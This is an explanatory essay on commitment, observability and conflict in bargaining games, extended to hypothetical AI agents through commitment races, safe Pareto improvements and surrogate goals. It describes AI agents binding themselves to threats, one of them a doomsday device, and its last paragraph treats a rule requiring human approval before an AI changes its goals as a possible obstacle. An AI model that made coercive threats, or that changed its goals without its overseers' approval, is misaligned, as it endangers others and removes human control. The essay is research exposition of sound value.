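Suppose B starts out flexible and can spend 1 dollar to bind itself to a demand for 60. If A can't see whether B has done so, A's offer will be the same either way, so B keeps its dollar. A can work this out, so it offers 30 and keeps 70. If A can see B's choice perfectly, B binds itself and A concedes, which leaves B with 59 dollars and A with 40. Neither case leads to a fight, but A ends up with 30 dollars less when it can inspect B.

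### When the first mover's choice is hard to see

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined what happens between these extremes, when the second mover sees the first mover's choice with a small chance of error. In Bagwell's example, a leader moves aggressively or moderately, and a follower gives way or holds firm. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

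| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by being moderate. So if the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader is moderate, the follower holds firm, and both get 4. If the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader does better by being aggressive, because the follower then gives way and the leader gets 5.

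Suppose the follower's reading of the move is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower that was certain the leader had been aggressive would dismiss any reading of "moderate" as an error and give way. The leader could then switch to the moderate move and almost certainly get the same response, for a payoff of 6. So the leader can't always be aggressive in equilibrium. A follower that is certain the leader has been moderate will likewise ignore its reading and hold firm, and the leader then has no reason to switch to the aggressive move. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and in it the leader gains nothing by moving first.

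Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, one of these equilibria always gives nearly the same outcome as perfect observation. In the example, the leader is aggressive 99 percent of the time. The follower always gives way after a reading of "aggressive" and does so about half the time after a reading of "moderate". The leader averages 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy found that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the readings are at least 75 percent accurate. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the point to games with more players. Except in games with unusual payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise stays almost the same when a little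 noise is added.

The same reasoning applies to the running example, even with the last section's crude pass-fail test, which passes 90 percent of committed Bs and 20 percent of flexible ones. If binding costs 1 dollar, there is an equilibrium in which 96 percent of Bs bind themselves. A concedes to every B that passes and to 95 percent of those that fail, because most Bs that fail are also committed. Fewer than one dispute in 200 ends in a fight, but A averages only 40 dollars, compared with the 70 it would get if it had no test and B had no reason to bind itself.

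The same test allows two other equilibria. In one, B never binds itself and A ignores the results. In the other, 40 percent of Bs bind themselves, but A concedes to only about 5 percent of those that pass the test, and 38 percent of disputes end in a fight. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria. Under it, players in Bagwell's game choose the equilibrium closest to the outcome under perfect observation.

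A small cost of observing the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise does. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy showed that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's move, both players get the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader whose move nobody checks has no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

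Their main applications are to firms choosing quantities or prices from a continuous range. In the running example B has only two options, so commitment can keep its value even when inspection has a small cost. If inspection costs A 10 cents, there is an equilibrium in which A inspects one B in 30 at random and concedes to the rest without looking. This is enough to make 299 Bs in 300 bind themselves, and B averages 59 dollars, the same as with free and perfect inspection.

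Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students, using a game with a similar structure. Each of the three groups had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different followers. The table shows how many leaders chose the aggressive move:

| Chance that the follower gets the wrong signal | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
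| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 1 percent noise, 18 of the 19 aggressive leaders in the last round got the response they wanted. The figure for perfect signals is oddly low, and Huck and Müller suspect those students were bored with a game they already understood. In the version published in 2000, which covers four levels of signal quality, they also found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Beginners facing 10 percent noise did behave more as Bagwell predicted, though, and the parties to a one-off dispute have no chance to practice.

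### When the demand itself is hard to read

Noise can also cause fights directly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a dispute in which one side claims part of a prize and the other sees only a noisy estimate of the claim before deciding whether to accept it or fight. Wolitzky's motivating examples include installations on disputed islands that might be for civilian or military use.

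Suppose B makes the claim in the 100-dollar dispute. In equilibrium, B claims exactly 70, which leaves A with 30, the same amount A would get from a fight. A accepts if its estimate of the claim is below some cutoff and otherwise fights. A can't always accept, because B would then claim more than 70 and A would be better off fighting. B could reduce the risk of a fight by claiming 69, but that would be worth less to B than the dollar it gave up. Announcing that the claim is modest doesn't help B either, because B would say the same about any claim.

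The risk depends on how noisy the estimate is. If its standard deviation is 4 dollars (a tenth of the 40 dollars a fight would destroy), the two sides agree 95 percent of the time. At 20 dollars they agree 70 percent of the time, and at 40 dollars only 38 percent. These figures are for the equilibrium with the fewest fights. Neither side has private information about its costs or strength, so Wolitzky suggests that imperfectly observed offers may belong on Fearon's list of explanations for war.

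When two sides take turns making claims, each does better if its rival sees its claims clearly while it sees the rival's poorly. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers to write its contracts and a chief executive too busy to study counteroffers. An AI developer might similarly build an agent that is easy for others to read but has little ability to read them.

If A and B deal with each other repeatedly, A can deter excessive claims by fighting whenever its estimate crosses an agreed line. This works if the estimates are good enough and B can see them too. If only A sees them, deterrence may be impossible, because B cannot tell whether A has let a violation pass. An inspector that wants to deter excessive claims may therefore need to share its results with the side it inspected.

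### When both sides can bind themselves

Better inspection solves the problem of disbelief, but it also makes commitments more profitable. Suppose both A and B can bind themselves to a demand for 60 dollars, at no cost, and each will see what the other has done. They choose at the same time:

| | B binds itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | Fight: 30 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
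| A stays flexible | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

A gains 10 dollars by binding itself if B stays flexible, but loses 10 dollars by doing so if B binds itself too. There are two equilibria in which exactly one agent binds itself, but identical agents have no obvious way to decide which one should.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent binds itself half the time. An agent that binds itself gets 60 if the other stays flexible and 30 if both are bound, because they then fight. An agent that stays flexible gets 40 if the other is bound and 50 if neither is. Both options average 45. The agents fight a quarter of the time, even though every commitment is real and visible to both sides. If neither could bind itself, they would always split the money evenly and get 50 each.

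These odds depend on accurate expectations. If each agent expects the other to bind itself 40 percent of the time, both bind themselves and they always fight, but if each expects 60 percent, neither does and they never fight. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, recommends asking what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other instead of what would happen in equilibrium.

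The risk also grows with the size of the demand:

| Demand | Chance that each agent binds itself | Risk of a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 6% | 48.75 |
| 60 | 50% | 25% | 45.00 |
| 65 | 75% | 56% | 38.75 |
| 69 | 95% | 90% | 31.95 |

An agent that can choose its demand has a reason to ask for more than 60. A flexible rival will concede anything up to 70, and against a bound rival there is a fight whatever the demand. This explains the results in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) for agents that can choose what to demand and bind themselves at a small cost. If commitments never fail, only three outcomes remain once the agents rule out strategies that can't be worthwhile. In two of them, one agent takes the entire gain from agreeing, which would be a split of 70 and 30 here. The third has a high probability of conflict.

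In an earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have authority over the other.

People seem less aggressive than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), participants could bind themselves to reject low offers before receiving one. They did so, but less than predicted.

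### When commitments may fail

Real attempts at commitment don't always succeed. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to analyse them in a formal model. In this model, the two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other side would lose, and then decides whether to back down.

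Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simplified version in which backing down is either free or prohibitively expensive. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is prohibitive for each side, and that two sides that both refuse to back down get nothing. If both plan to ask for 50 dollars, one of them can gain by asking for 60 instead:

- It gets 60 if it is stuck and its rival can back down (16 percent of the time).
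- It accepts 50 if only its rival is stuck (16 percent).
- It gets 55 if both can back down and they split the difference (64 percent).
- It gets nothing if both are stuck (4 percent).

That averages 52.80 dollars, so the even split is not an equilibrium. When both ask for 60, each averages 48, and 4 percent of negotiations fail. In this version, if the chance of being stuck is below one half, negotiations can fail in every equilibrium.

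Ellingsen and Miettinen also modelled commitments that may fail, but they gave each one a fixed chance of holding, whatever the demand. A larger demand then gets an agent more if its commitment holds and its rival's fails, and makes no difference in any other case, so both agents demand everything.

Dutta counters that a greedy demand makes the rival less likely to back down. Suppose A has asked for 50 dollars and must pay 40 cents for every dollar by which it retreats. If B insists on 60, A can retreat by 10 dollars, pay 4 and keep 36, which is better than fighting. If B insists on 65, A would have to retreat by 15 and would keep only 29, so it fights. B therefore has a reason to limit its demand so that A will concede.

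In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides learn each other's costs almost exactly before deciding. Disagreement never occurs in equilibrium if the two costs are always equal, or if they are independent and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. Dutta's example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew at first how the public would react, but rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had much more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

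This optimism may not extend to commitments in code. Dutta also found that disagreement is always possible if backing down carries either no penalty or a prohibitive one, even when both sides know which. A program that can't accept less than 60 dollars is this kind of commitment. A penalty that grows with the size of the retreat would be closer to Dutta's safer case. Dutta (2023) studied such penalties in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, using a game where the two sides can make new demands after failing to agree. They agree at once if they never follow a plan that both would rather renegotiate. Otherwise they may start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

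Another way to limit the damage is to let commitments expire. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), each commitment lapses at a random time. The two sides still begin with incompatible demands, but they hold out only until one commitment lapses, and then they agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement.

### Why a better view can mean more fights

In the last section, better inspection reduced the risk of a fight in most cases because the share of committed agents was fixed. When agents choose whether to bind themselves, better inspection can increase that risk. In the case where both can demand 60 dollars, suppose a flexible agent recognises its rival's commitment only some of the time. It concedes when it recognises the commitment, but otherwise it holds out for an even split and they fight.

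| Chance of recognising a commitment | Chance that each agent binds itself | Risk of a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% or less | 0% | 0% | 50.00 |
| 70% | 13% | 8% | 48.38 |
| 80% | 33% | 20% | 46.00 |
| 90% | 44% | 24% | 45.19 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 45.00 |

When recognition is poor, binding isn't worth the risk because the rival is too likely to call. Once the chance of recognition passes two thirds, binding becomes worthwhile, and the extra commitments cause more fights than better recognition prevents. Clifton argues that, for AI systems in general, a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often, even if perfect credibility would remove conflicts caused by private information. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise warns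 that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

The table assumes that every agent starts out flexible and can bind itself without using any resources, so it doesn't show that inspection is harmful overall. If some agents are committed anyway, for instance because of a law or a flaw in their training, recognising them still prevents fights. The net effect of inspection depends on how many agents are already committed and how many more would commit if they expected to be believed.

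### The race to commit first

In the two-sided example, the agents choose at the same time. If A can bind itself first and B sees this, B concedes and A gets 60 dollars. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this incentive could lead to disaster among agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents want to commit as soon as possible, and may do so before thinking carefully about what to demand or learning what others are demanding.

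Gathering information can be a disadvantage. If A has already bound itself and B finds out, B's best response is to take 40 dollars. If B hasn't looked, it can still bind itself in the hope that A is flexible, and if A expects this, A has less reason to bind itself. B may therefore choose not to inspect A, even when inspection is free.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda adds the problem of delay. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before learning of the other's decision. Suppose two agents each commit at a random moment during the same day unless they have already seen the other commit. If verification takes an hour, the chance that both commit is about 8 percent. If it takes a minute, the chance is about 0.1 percent. But agents in a race won't choose random moments, and if both act in the first minute, even fast verification may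 be too slow.

Racing to commit would lose its appeal if the slower agent did not always give in. Clifton mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose B thinks an even split is fair and A has bound itself to demand 60 dollars. B could concede with a probability slightly below two thirds and otherwise fight. A would then average just under 50 dollars, so it would have done better to ask for 50. If A demanded 55, B could concede almost 80 percent of the time and still leave A no better off than with an even split.

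If A has already bound itself, this policy gives B an average of about 37 dollars instead of the 40 it could get by always conceding, and more than a third of these disputes end in a fight. The benefit comes from discouraging A beforehand, so B has to be bound to the policy, and A has to know about it before choosing its demand. Agents with different ideas of fairness would still fight sometimes, though less often if their ideas were close.

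### Commitments that respond to other commitments

B could try to avoid a clash by demanding 60 dollars unless A has made an incompatible commitment, in which case B accepts whatever A leaves it. Two agents with this policy might settle on an even split. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda explains why they may not adopt it. If A sees that B will withdraw its demand, A has a strong incentive to make a high demand, so B may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

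Against a rival with the conditional policy, an agent earns 60 dollars by making an unconditional demand and 50 by using the conditional policy too. Against a rival making an unconditional demand, it earns 40 dollars with the conditional policy and 30 with an unconditional demand of its own. These are the same four payoffs as in the original choice between binding and staying flexible, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent makes an unconditional demand half the time, and a quarter of encounters still end in a fight.

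A condition that rewards restraint works better. B could bind itself to accept an even split from any agent that will accept one, and to fight any agent that is bound to demand more. An unconditional demand for 60 dollars would then earn A only 30, so A would do better to accept 50. This works only if A can read B's policy before binding itself and B can tell what kind of policy A has. They must also agree on what split is reasonable, or their policies will conflict.

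### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make clashes between demands less destructive when they happen. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI), an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, is a rule that turns each agent's original bargaining program into a new one. For every combination of original programs in some range, the new programs must give every agent at least as much as the originals did. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, because each keeps making the demand it would have made anyway.

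One kind of SPI adds a fallback to each program. If the other agent's program has no fallback, the new program behaves like the original. If the other program has one, the new program makes the original demand, but after a clash it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same thing. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With fallbacks, they could fight for control without the device, or simulate a war and honour the result.

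Suppose A and B agree that if both are bound to 60 dollars, they will hold a limited contest that costs each of them 10 dollars instead of 20. Each still has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so a clash is now worth 40 dollars to each instead of 30. If they bind themselves as often as before, each averages 47.50 dollars instead of 45.

But the cheaper contest also makes binding more attractive. Against a bound rival, binding now earns the same 40 dollars as conceding, and against a flexible one it still earns 60 instead of 50. If the agents respond to this, both always bind themselves, every encounter leads to a contest, and each gets only 40, which leaves them worse off than without the SPI. The definition of an SPI allows this because it compares outcomes for given original strategies and doesn't cover how agents choose those strategies.

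Agents might therefore agree to an SPI only if they can check that it won't lead their rivals to demand more. The agenda describes two possible tests. Under participation independence, an agent's demand must be the same as if its rival had refused the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it must be the same as if the agent had known in advance that its rival would refuse. The agents that always bind themselves can pass the first test, because they demand 60 from everyone. They fail the second, because they would have bound themselves less often if they had expected a full-scale fight. Researchers have not settled whether the second test is necessary.

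An SPI can also redirect threats. In a scheme called surrogate goals, an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about a new, harmless goal, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds, than about the agent's original goals. A rival that would have threatened to destroy the agent's data centre can now threaten to simulate clouds instead and expect at least the same concessions. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the data centre survives.

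The scheme requires the successor to give in to the harmless threat as often as it would have given in to the original one, and the rival has to believe this. The order of decisions may also matter, because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal may set them too high, knowing that carried-out threats will no longer hurt it. If it adopts the goal first, its successor sets the demands while caring about the threats it will face.

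A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would choose on its own to use an SPI. Its SPI guarantees each agent at least what it would have got by conceding everything its rival demanded, which is 40 dollars in the example. The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, that neither expects rivals that refuse the SPI to punish it for taking part, and that each can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Testing a copy or reading its reasoning gives only partial evidence of this. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals might need less verification, because a rival could just check that the agent's goal had changed.

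An agent can also lose the option of using an SPI. If B has irrevocably bound itself to fight whenever it gets less than 60 dollars, it can't later agree to a limited contest, even if A offers one and both would gain, unless B's commitment included that exception from the start. Developers could also accidentally rule out an SPI, for example by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war had already killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but it isn't certain enough to ignore the risk that an early, hasty commitment will prevent this.
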